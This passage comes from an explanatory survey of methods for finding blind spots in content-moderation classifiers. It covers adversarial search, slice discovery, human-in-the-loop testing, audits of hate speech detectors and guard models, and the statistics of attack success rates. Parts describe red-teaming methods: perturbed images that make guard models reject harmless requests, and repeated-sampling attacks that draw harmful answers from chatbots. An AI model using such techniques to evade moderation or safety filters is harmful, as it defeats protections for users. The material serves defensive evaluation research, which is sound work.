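| BERT-ATTACK | scores | 76 to 910 per text | none | not rewarded |
| Universal triggers | weights | batches of texts during the search, then none | same words work on most inputs | one pattern per search |
| ReinforceBug | scores | not reported | learned policy, limited to a word list | not rewarded |
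| XARELLO | scores | 8 to 691 per text, after up to 1.6 million in training | learned policy for one classifier | discourages repeating an edit on the same text |
| Image agents of Domico and colleagues | scores | 103 to 344 per success, after training | learned policy for one classifier | not rewarded |
| TREPAT | scores | at most 50 per text | none | not rewarded |
| Rainbow Teaming | the chatbot's answers | about 2,000 for 100 categories | each find can be the starting point for others | required, within categories that people choose |

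## Can blind spots be found without an adversary?

Some blind spots can be found without an adversary. The searches described so far generate their own inputs, so someone has to check that each altered post still deserves its label. Other methods look for patterns in a classifier's errors on existing content, or ask people to supply examples. These methods can find a blind spot only if the data contain examples of it or someone thinks of it.

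### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues collected the errors of the hate-speech and adult-content classifiers mentioned earlier through a game called Beat the Machine, which workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk played for money. Both classifiers were meant to keep advertisements off pages with that kind of content.

The rules took several attempts to get right. At first, players couldn't tell whether they were doing well, because they had to wait, sometimes for hours, while other people judged the pages they submitted. The team then showed players the classifier's verdict immediately. The team mainly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had missed, but most players submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easy to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The team therefore split the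 game in two, one for each direction of error, and rejected irrelevant pages automatically.

In the final version, a player earned one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each error that human judges confirmed. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, reaching the full amount when it was nearly certain. A player also earned a little for a page that the classifier got right but was unsure about.

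Student interns checked pages sampled evenly across the range of the classifier's scores, a method that covers more doubtful cases than purely random checking. They found errors in 16% of the pages they checked for adult content and 9% of those they checked for hate speech, compared with over 25% and 27% of the players' submissions.

These rates are not quite comparable. Players saw the verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so their rate leaves out the pages they tried and dropped, while the interns' rate includes every page they checked. The kinds of error are better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most of the interns' errors were near the threshold. A model trained on the players' errors also did badly on the interns' errors, and vice versa, so the two methods were finding different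 kinds of error.

### Choosing which group to check next

Beat the Machine left players to work out where to look for blind spots. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated that search, so people only had to label items. Their method starts with unlabelled items that the classifier has assigned to one class with a confidence above 0.65. For moderation, that class would usually be "harmless".

The method first divides these items into groups with similar features and scores, and gives each group a short description. A person then labels one item at a time, and a bandit algorithm chooses which group the next item comes from. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between trying them all and playing the best one so far.

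The algorithm checks one item from each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

e ÷ n + √(2 × ln t ÷ n)

where n is the number of items checked in the group, e is the number of errors among them, and t is the number of checks in all groups together. The first term favours groups where errors are common, and the second favours groups that have had few checks.

Suppose a classifier has confidently passed a large number of posts, and the method has sorted them into three groups. After 20 checks, the results are:

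| Group | Checks | Errors | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football chants | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| Film reviews | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Recipes | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The algorithm picks a recipe next, because two checks are too few to rule the group out. If that recipe is harmless too, the group's total falls to 1.42 and the algorithm returns to the chants. The full method also subtracts the cost of labelling and gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked items.

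The team tested the method on film and product reviews and on the photographs of cats and dogs, mostly after removing certain kinds of example from the training data to create blind spots. The errors were concentrated in fewer groups than they would have been with random grouping. On the photographs, the method did better than checking items at random or checking those with the lowest confidence.

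The method would be harder to use for moderation. If one post in a million follows a pattern, and the method groups that post with ten thousand ordinary ones, nearly every check in the group will find nothing and the algorithm will move on to other groups. The method works only if the features it uses for grouping separate the pattern from everything else, and Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that they do.

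*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a method that learns simple rules approximating a classifier's confident predictions. A bandit algorithm chooses which rules to show to crowd workers, who try to write examples that contradict them. On three datasets, this found confident errors more efficiently than earlier methods.

### Sorting errors into groups

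A company with a large labelled test set already knows which items its classifier got wrong. A program can then sort them into groups that a person could name, which researchers call slice discovery. (A slice is a set of examples with something in common.)

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a widely used method of this kind. Suppose a classifier for bird photographs has learned to rely on the sky and wrongly reports birds in pictures of empty skies. Domino would look for this slice of the data in three steps.

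1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings, and so do images and phrases that match.
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the whole class. From a list of thousands of phrases, it picks the one that best matches what is left, which here might be "sky".

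In the second step, the algorithm assumes that each slice S has its own typical embeddings, true labels and verdicts. It measures how well an image with embedding z, true label y and verdict v fits the slice as

P(S) × P(z | S) × P(y | S)^γ × P(v | S)^γ

The constant γ sets how much the labels and verdicts affect the grouping. When γ is zero, the program groups images only by similarity, and when it is very large, the program groups all false alarms together, whatever they show.

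In tests on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, taken from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, Domino found the slice in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of phrase named the slice correctly 35% to 41% of the time. When the weakness came from a misleading correlation, as in the bird example, simply sorting the images by their true labels and the classifier's verdicts worked better than Domino's clustering.

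### Planting blind spots to see who finds them

A test of slice discovery is hard to interpret if nobody knows how many blind spots the classifier has. Plumb and colleagues therefore built classifiers with blind spots they had chosen. The classifiers learned to recognize whether a computer-generated picture contained a square. In the training data, all pictures of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle, had the wrong label. The classifiers correctly classified almost no pictures of the mislabeled kind, but 99% of other pictures.

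Each method could return ten groups of pictures. A group counted as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that blind spot, and a blind spot counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. For example, a method would find a blind spot of 100 pictures by returning two non-overlapping groups of 45 that each include 42 of those pictures. About 93% of each group belongs to the blind spot, and together the groups cover 84% of it.

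The team then repeated the test on real photographs, with blind spots such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table shows the average share of blind spots that each method found. The team's own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the classifier's internal representation of each image to a point on a plane before clustering.

| Method | Found in generated pictures | Found in photographs |
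|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

On the generated pictures, only 2% to 9% of the groups were false alarms. The methods did worse when a classifier had more blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. All except Spotlight were also worse at finding narrower blind spots. Both results matter for moderation, where the blind spots are narrow and nobody knows how many there are. However, the planted blind spots came from wrong labels, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

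### Can people say what a group has in common?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery helps people describe real weaknesses. They used a model that recognizes objects in photographs, and they planted no errors in it. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Each set came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors, and the students didn't know which.

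The team then gathered up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's sets, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

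These figures cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the team found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each of the others. The excluded descriptions may well include the narrowest.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the photographs in a set clearly had something in common. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on those two methods. This fits the earlier warning about zebras with people, since these methods pick out a model's errors and leave out similar pictures that it gets right. The students also disagreed with each other. All three who saw a set gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot.

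### Toxic comments

Most of this research is on images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that slice discovery for text has covered only a few narrow tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment. There are some recent exceptions.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran four methods on a toxicity classifier and the CivilComments forum data. Their own method, MCSD, links each comment to its nearest neighbours, meaning the comments with the most similar embeddings. It then gives each comment i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how far the comment belongs to the slice, and chooses the weights that maximize

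Σ wᵢ × lᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × qᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ measures how badly the classifier did on comment i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if comment j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours comments the classifier gets wrong, the second favours comments that are close together, and λ sets the balance between them. A cap on the total weight keeps the slice small.

The classifier recognized 61.2% of all toxic comments but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. It recognized 46% to 56% of those in the slices from the other three methods. Among harmless comments, PlaneSpot returned a slice on which the classifier did better than average.

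The team gave ChatGPT ten comments from MCSD's slice and ten from all the toxic comments, and asked how the two sets differed. From its answer and their own reading, they concluded that the classifier tends to pass toxic comments that speak very positively about minority groups. This blind spot is plausible, but ten comments are a small sample, and Johnson and colleagues showed how easily a group like this can mislead. Testing the classifier on new comments that fit the description would show whether the blind spot is real.

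A person can also help with the sorting. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a procedure in which a program picks examples and a person labels whether each belongs to a given slice. In one test on toxicity data, 250 labels from a pool of 12,504 examples were enough to train a model that recognized members of the slice with 85.8% accuracy. Slices of comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, but recognition of slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, barely improved with fewer than 1,000. The slices were categories already present in the data, so the results show how many labels a program needs to recognize a known slice, but not whether it would find an unknown one.

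Clustering also tends to produce groups that nobody can name. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), newer methods often tag each example with its attributes first, then group the examples by tag. This makes the groups easier to understand, but the methods can miss a blind spot that has no tag.

### A language model proposes, a person decides

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used a language model to invent new examples. Each test in their tool, AdaTest, pairs an input with an expected result. For example, a classifier should not label a neutral statement about immigration as negative. People have long written such tests by hand, including whole test suites for hate speech, but this is slow and depends on what they think of.

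AdaTest shows GPT-3 about seven existing tests on a topic, favouring those that the target model fails or nearly fails, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more. The program runs the new tests on the target model and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid ones, which guide the next round. One user began with a complaint about food that a sentiment classifier correctly scored 0 for "positive". The user accepted one suggestion after another and reached complaints that scored 0.28, 0.6 and finally 0.94.

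AdaTest is close to being an adversary, since it uses the target model's scores to decide what to try next. But a person approves each example before the search builds on it. If that person judges well, this keeps the search from drifting towards text whose label has changed, which automated searches tend to do.

Ten people with experience in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. Another 24 people without a technical background looked for harmless political statements that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a page that updated the score while they typed. They always used that page first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though the researchers estimated that practice could account for a factor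 of 2.5 at most.

Half of these 24 people were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other raters judged a statement appropriate about twice as often when its writer belonged to the side it was written for. People who test a moderation model on behalf of a group they don't belong to may therefore report many failures that the group would not recognize.

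The team also retrained models on the failures they found, and this often caused new ones. For example, one sentiment classifier had labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After retraining on those statements, it began to label strongly negative statements as neutral. Another round of testing exposed this problem, and failures usually became hard to find after three or four rounds.

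### Patterns that nobody has posted yet

Slice discovery is difficult in moderation because it needs correct labels. In a platform's own records, a harmful post that nobody flagged looks like a harmless post that the classifier rightly passed, so the platform would have to label a random sample independently. In the earlier example of 20 posts in 20,000, people would have to label millions of random posts to collect the 20. Clustering might then separate them from the classifier's other misses if their embeddings are similar enough.

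Adversarial search can find patterns that are missing from the data. The Go program KataGo did not learn to handle rings of stones from self-play, which suggests that rings rarely decided those games. An opponent with a reason to build rings revealed this weakness, which clustering KataGo's mistakes from self-play would probably have missed.

A person or a language model can also try to guess unseen failures from known ones. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) asked crowd workers and GPT-3.5 to explain a classifier's confident errors, suggest a different way it might fail on the same topic, and write new training examples for both. Retraining on these examples reduced confident errors by an average of 19% across three text tasks, none of them moderation (22% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16% with the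 crowd workers'). The team did not know what blind spots the classifiers had, so the drop in errors is only indirect evidence that retraining fixed any of them.

One advantage of errors on real content is that users have run into them, while an adversary may focus on text that nobody would write.

The two approaches can also work together. An adversarial search produces many separate failures, and a slice discovery method could sort them into groups for people to describe. Testing each description on new examples, as Johnson and colleagues did, would then show which groups are real blind spots.

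## What blind spots have been found in moderation models?

Researchers found most of the documented blind spots in moderation models with fixed tests, in which a team prepares inputs in advance, runs them through a model and counts the mistakes. Unlike a search, a fixed test gives a failure rate for each kind of input.

These tests also reveal weaknesses that are not blind spots. Some models score low on average on a broad kind of post, such as sarcasm, but nobody can predict which sarcastic posts they will miss.

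### Testing one rule at a time

In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a collection of short test posts for hate speech classifiers. They chose its 29 types of test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Each type checks one ability, an approach from software engineering called functional testing. In 18 of the types the posts are hateful, for example because they contain threats or slurs. In the other 11 they are harmless, though many closely resemble the hateful ones.

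A classifier that has learned to flag any post containing a slur will correctly flag a hundred posts that use slurs as insults, but it will also wrongly flag a hundred posts in which people use the same words about themselves. A test with only the first hundred would make the classifier look perfect. Testing on both sets shows that it ignores how the writer is using the word.

One way to read such a pair is to subtract the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags from the share of hateful ones. The gap is 100 percentage points if the classifier separates the two perfectly, and zero if it can't tell them apart, however many hateful posts it flags.

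*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that research models tested in 2021 had trouble with reclaimed slurs, neutral sentences that mention a minority group, and counter-speech (posts that argue against hate speech). Their performance also varied by group. Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service, did better but still had trouble with counter-speech, negated statements and reclaimed slurs.

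### Condemning hate speech and reclaiming slurs

Language models have not solved these problems. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave HateCheck's 3,901 posts to three fairly small open models and asked whether each post was hate speech. They repeated the test with many definitions of hate speech in the instructions. The table shows the average share of posts each model got wrong.

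| Type of post | Hateful? | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | no | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Refers to hate speech to condemn it | no | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | no | 71% | 5% | 48% |
| Uses a slur as an insult | yes | 5% | 39% | 18% |
| Abuses a person, but not as a member of a group | no | 62% | 34% | 44% |
| Demeans a group indirectly | yes | 5% | 42% | 29% |
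| Mentions a group neutrally | no | 8% | under 1% | 3% |

All three models, each from a different developer, did worst on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as a post calling anyone who says they hate gay people a bigot. Llama 3, which had the best overall score, still flagged 94% of these posts. If a platform removed flagged posts, people who speak up against abuse would lose theirs. Melis and colleagues conclude that the models still rely on particular words or sentence structures.

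Models vary more in how they handle reclaimed slurs. Llama 3 flagged 95% of the posts that used slurs as insults but also 71% of those with reclaimed slurs, a gap of 24 points. Mistral missed far more of the insults, but its gap was 56 points because it hardly ever flagged a reclaimed slur. Mistral was therefore better at telling the two uses apart, which its score on the hateful posts alone would not show.

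Explaining the rule to the models had mixed effects. When the definition added that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on the misleading harmless posts fell from 35% to 23%. But the share of subtly phrased hate speech it missed rose from 19% to 27%. Llama 3's error rate on the misleading harmless posts rose from 48% without a definition to between 54% and 67% with the reported definitions.

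Larger and newer models do better on HateCheck as a whole. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) reports accuracies of 95% for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 and 93% for gpt-oss-20b. These averages don't show whether the models still fail on counter-speech. The average test type has only about 135 of the 3,901 posts, so a model could misclassify every post of one type and still score 95%.

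### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used several public datasets, each split about evenly between hateful and harmless posts. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements that are hostile without using slurs. Civil Comments contains longer comments from online forums, and HateXplain contains short, often crude posts from social networks. Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful posts that the service missed, then the share of harmless posts that it flagged.

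| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52%, 7% | 8%, 8% | 20%, 44% |
| Google | 36%, 39% | 2%, 58% | 4%, 77% |
| Microsoft | 64%, 16% | 28%, 20% | 10%, 61% |
| OpenAI | 33%, 6% | 26%, 17% | 9%, 41% |
| Perspective | 75%, 1% | 21%, 3% | 21%, 42% |

(OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably too low. The reported accuracy of 70% implies that it missed about 54%.)

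Four of the five services missed far more hate speech when it was indirect, and all five flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Some of the misses come from where the threshold is set. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, but it scored the hateful post higher than the harmless one in 83% of comparisons, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the posts it missed.

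Google's results for some groups are harder to fix. Half of the 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people were harmless, but Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts, nearly all of an easily described category. When half of a HateXplain test set concerned Jewish people, the service ranked posts worse than chance, which moving the threshold can't fix.

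The audit's design may partly explain the size of the problem. Each service returns scores for several categories, and the team used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset, so a service with more matching categories has more chances to cross the threshold.

The other services had smaller gaps between groups. Amazon and Perspective ranked posts about women more accurately than posts about LGBTQ people, and Microsoft ranked ToxiGen posts about LGBTQ people no better than chance. Most services often missed hate speech against disabled people. OpenAI's ranking accuracy on ToxiGen was the most even, ranging from 82% to 93% across all eight groups.

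Comparing groups this way has a weakness, because the posts about one group may be harder to judge. The team therefore also took sentences mentioning a minority, replaced only that term with one for the corresponding majority, and compared the two scores. Most minority terms raised the score of a harmless sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, terms for gay people raised it by 0.24 on average, and the broader label LGBTQ+ raised it by 0.05. A rise of 0.24 would take a sentence scoring 0.35 past a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service raised scores most for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly, which may help explain why hate speech against them is easier to miss.

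A model can learn this shortcut from its training data, much as colour misled the classifier for cats and dogs. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for one of these groups were labelled "hate speech".

The team read 928 of the services' false alarms and 1,086 of their misses and sorted them by likely cause. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms at every service. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms and none of Google's or Perspective's. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's.

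These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they depend on how common each kind of post is in the data. If 9% of a service's false alarms are counter-speech, the service might be flagging all counter-speech or only a little of it. The audit confirms that the failures HateCheck isolates also occur in commercial products, but it doesn't establish that they are blind spots there.

### Hostility phrased as argument

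Su and colleagues tested moderation models on what they call soft hate speech, posts that argue for excluding a group without insulting it. A writer might appeal to a widely shared value, such as public safety, then make a claim about a group, and leave the reader to conclude that the group should be excluded.

The team began with 4,745 openly hateful posts from existing datasets. A language model identified the conclusion behind each post and wrote a calm argument for it. It then produced two vaguer versions, one that refers to the group only indirectly and one that reads like a casual post with disclaimers. The table shows the share of posts each selected model flagged and the average for all twelve models.

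| Model | Open hate speech | Argued | Group left vague | Hostility left vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 36% | 18% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97% | 74% | 57% | 42% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard model) | 82% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (guard model) | 71% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (guard model) | 58% | 28% | 71% | 42% |
| Average of twelve models | 77% | 44% | 33% | 21% |

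Every model flagged fewer of the argued posts than of the originals, but the way the posts were selected exaggerates the drop. At least eight of eleven detectors had already flagged each of the openly hateful originals, and several of those detectors were among the twelve models tested, which raised the first column. The argued posts had to get past two other hate speech classifiers to be included, which lowered the other columns.

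Some of the rewritten posts may also no longer be hateful. Three annotators checked 500 examples of each rewritten version. By majority vote, 85% of the argued posts were still hateful, compared with 76% of those with a vague group and 64% of those with vague hostility. Even if every post the models flagged was truly hateful, the average model caught at most 33% of the hateful posts with vague hostility (21 ÷ 64), and GPT-5 mini at most 78%. Correcting for the labels reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it.

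It isn't clear that a moderation model should flag these posts at all. Su and colleagues describe soft hate speech as avoiding explicit policy violations, so a classifier that enforces such a policy is right to pass it, and any fault lies in the policy. The models did worst on politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the argued posts against gay people and 20% of those against "elites". The 20% figure seems to rest on only 30 posts, and many platforms don't protect elites as a group.

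The main test contains no harmless posts, so a model could score 100% by flagging everything. The team also built a small matched set of harmless posts, in which the same kind of argument leads to a friendly conclusion. With those posts included, GPT-5 mini was right 73% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 62% and gpt-oss-20b 55%. Annotators agreed with the intended labels 86% of the time on a similar balanced sample, so people were better than the models at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

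To find out why, the team gave three models each post along with the unstated step in its argument. Qwen3 4B then flagged 92% of the vaguest posts, up from 23%. The team thinks the models recognize hostility but fail to infer what the argument implies. That is plausible, but the added step often states outright that the group is harmful, which makes the post much easier to flag.

Hostility phrased as argument is close to a blind spot for Llama Guard 3 1B, which caught almost none of the vaguest posts. GPT-5 mini only has a low average catch rate on this kind of hostility, since it catches about half of even the vaguest posts and nobody has described what the ones it misses have in common.

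### Text written by language models

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested whether hate speech detectors, most of them trained on human writing, also work on machine-written text. They had six language models write about 34 groups, using both hostile and friendly instructions, and labelled 3,641 of the resulting samples as hateful and 4,197 as harmless by hand. They ran the detectors on these samples and on posts written by people. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

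| Detector | Text from GPT-3.5 | Text from GPT-4 | Text by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Detoxify, original | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LFTW | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| TweetHate | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| HSBERT | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight detectors did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness as language models improve. Perspective's decline came from false alarms, not from missing more hate speech. Its accuracy on harmless text fell from 82% for GPT-3.5 to 46% for GPT-4. Those figures and the F1 scores imply that it caught about 94% of the hateful samples from GPT-3.5 and about 98% of those from GPT-4.

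The two sets also differ in their proportion of hateful samples, since most of the GPT-3.5 samples were hateful and most of the GPT-4 samples were harmless. That difference alone would have lowered Perspective's score only to about 0.84.

GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, including when it was praising a group. Profanity appeared in 53% of its harmless samples and 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective wrongly flagged 54% and 19% of those samples, respectively. These rates are so close that Perspective may have been flagging nearly every harmless text with a swear word and almost nothing else. They don't prove that the flagged texts were the ones with profanity, but testing Perspective on new friendly sentences that contain swearing would settle it. If this explanation is right, the blind spot concerns swearing rather than newer language models.

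Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. On the original GPT-4 samples, Perspective scored 0.61 and a newer OpenAI moderation model 0.66, almost the same as before. They also gave the original instructions to current models. The versions of GPT-4, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b they used produced no hateful text, so a detector's only possible errors on their output were false alarms. A small Mistral model produced 1,253 hateful samples. They labelled the new data with a language model that had agreed with the human labels on 86% of the original samples.

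Scores for particular groups were less stable. In the first study, Perspective scored 0.67 on machine-written text about gay people, its lowest for any group, but 0.80 on human-written text about them. A low score for a group in one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model does consistently worse on that group.

Becker and colleagues found a much larger problem for the same group. Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when they went back to the original results, so they blamed the thresholds they had chosen. The false flags fit the word-swapping test in the commercial audit, where terms for gay people raised scores.

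### Harmless images that guard models reject

An adversary can also look for false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that check images together with a user's request. They made small changes to harmless photographs of everyday scenes to try to make the guard model reject them. Someone could post such images online, and people who later used them in ordinary requests would be blocked.

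The team had white-box access to four guard models. When they paired the altered images with realistic requests that they had not used to make the alterations, the models rejected 76% to 86% of the requests. The models rejected almost none with the unaltered images, partly because the team had replaced any request that triggered a false alarm on the original image. The team could also usually choose the reason for the rejection. For example, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 81% of one set of altered images as violent crime.

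These failures are repeatable, since the same image causes them with many different requests. But they aren't a blind spot, because the altered photographs look much like any others and a person could not pick out the next one that will cause a failure. They also rarely carry over between models. Images made for one guard model fooled another less than 4% of the time, which the team attributes to differences in how the models process images. By contrast, several unrelated models misclassify counter-speech posts that nobody has altered.

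Simple processing before the check helped a little. Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 78% of the photographs when the changes to them were smaller. Compressing the images first lowered this to 71%, and averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 61%.

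## How do you measure what a search has missed?

A list of known blind spots doesn't show how many are left. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the target model err while the content keeps its true label. That rate depends heavily on how the researchers ran the search, and it covers only the failures they found. Estimating the rest takes other methods, some borrowed from medicine and ecology.

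### What an attack success rate counts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often compare unlike quantities, as a medical trial would if it compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. The paper's examples are attacks on chatbots, but the same problems apply to content classifiers.

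One published comparison credited a new attack with a success rate of 89% and an older one with 31%. The new attack collected 392 answers to each harmful request and kept the one that looked most harmful. The older attack got one answer. If a single try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 392, that is 98%.

A content classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resubmitting a post achieves nothing, but each rewrite is a new try. Suppose 2% of an adversary's rewrites get past the classifier and are still harmful. If the rewrites succeed or fail independently, the adversary succeeds on 2% of seeds with one rewrite each and about 64% with fifty, even though neither the classifier nor the adversary has changed.

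The number of tries can also change which of two models looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five chatbots, up to 10,000 times each. A version of Meta's Llama gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than a version of the Chinese model Qwen until about 1,000 tries per request, after which the order reversed. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Similarly, among the text-editing searches described earlier, TREPAT did best with a limit of 50 queries per text but lost to an older method with a limit of 250.

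Comparisons also go wrong when the judge makes different mistakes on different targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each fail on exactly half of the attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge counts as failures 90% of the first chatbot's real failures and 30% of its acceptable answers, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. In a real case, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% against one version of Claude and 40% against another, while a language model judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

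The starting examples also affect the results. One benchmark contains 160 supposedly harmful requests, and chatbots answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable rule. The team found that only one of the ten requests about politics clearly violated its intended policy. Mislabelled starting examples would inflate the results of a search for a content classifier's blind spots in the same way.

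One confirmed failure is enough to show that a weakness exists. Comparing rates requires setting the starting examples, the number of tries and the definition of success beforehand, then checking the judge separately on each target.

### When random tests find nothing

Random testing has the advantage that even a result of zero is informative. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

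p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model passes 3,000 random tests, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For moderation, the equivalent question is whether the people labelling the posts would have recognized the harm.

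*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The posts in a suspected blind spot are a subgroup too. In the earlier example, 20 of 20,000 harmful posts followed a particular pattern. Even if a classifier had caught all 20, its failure rate on that pattern could be as high as 14%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, which is better than 3 ÷ n for a sample this small.) If the sample had contained no posts with the pattern, the failure rate could be as high as 100%. But once someone has described a suspected pattern, testing the classifier on 300 new posts that fit the description would lower the upper limit on its failure rate to 1%, provided it catches them all.

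Looking for a rare failure without a description is much harder. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling over. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The chance that 10,000 random tests would show no fall is

(1 − 1/110,000)^10,000 ≈ 91%

If 10,000 test episodes produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 3,333. That limit is correct, but it is 33 times the real rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training took.

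Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. The team compared 50 versions saved at different points in training. 36 of them never fell during the evaluation, so the test gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

### Testing where failure is likely

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of test runs needed by training a second model to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used records they already had from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often.

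The search then draws 10,000 random starting positions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. It needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The relative difference in time was smaller. Random testing would have taken 77 hours, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

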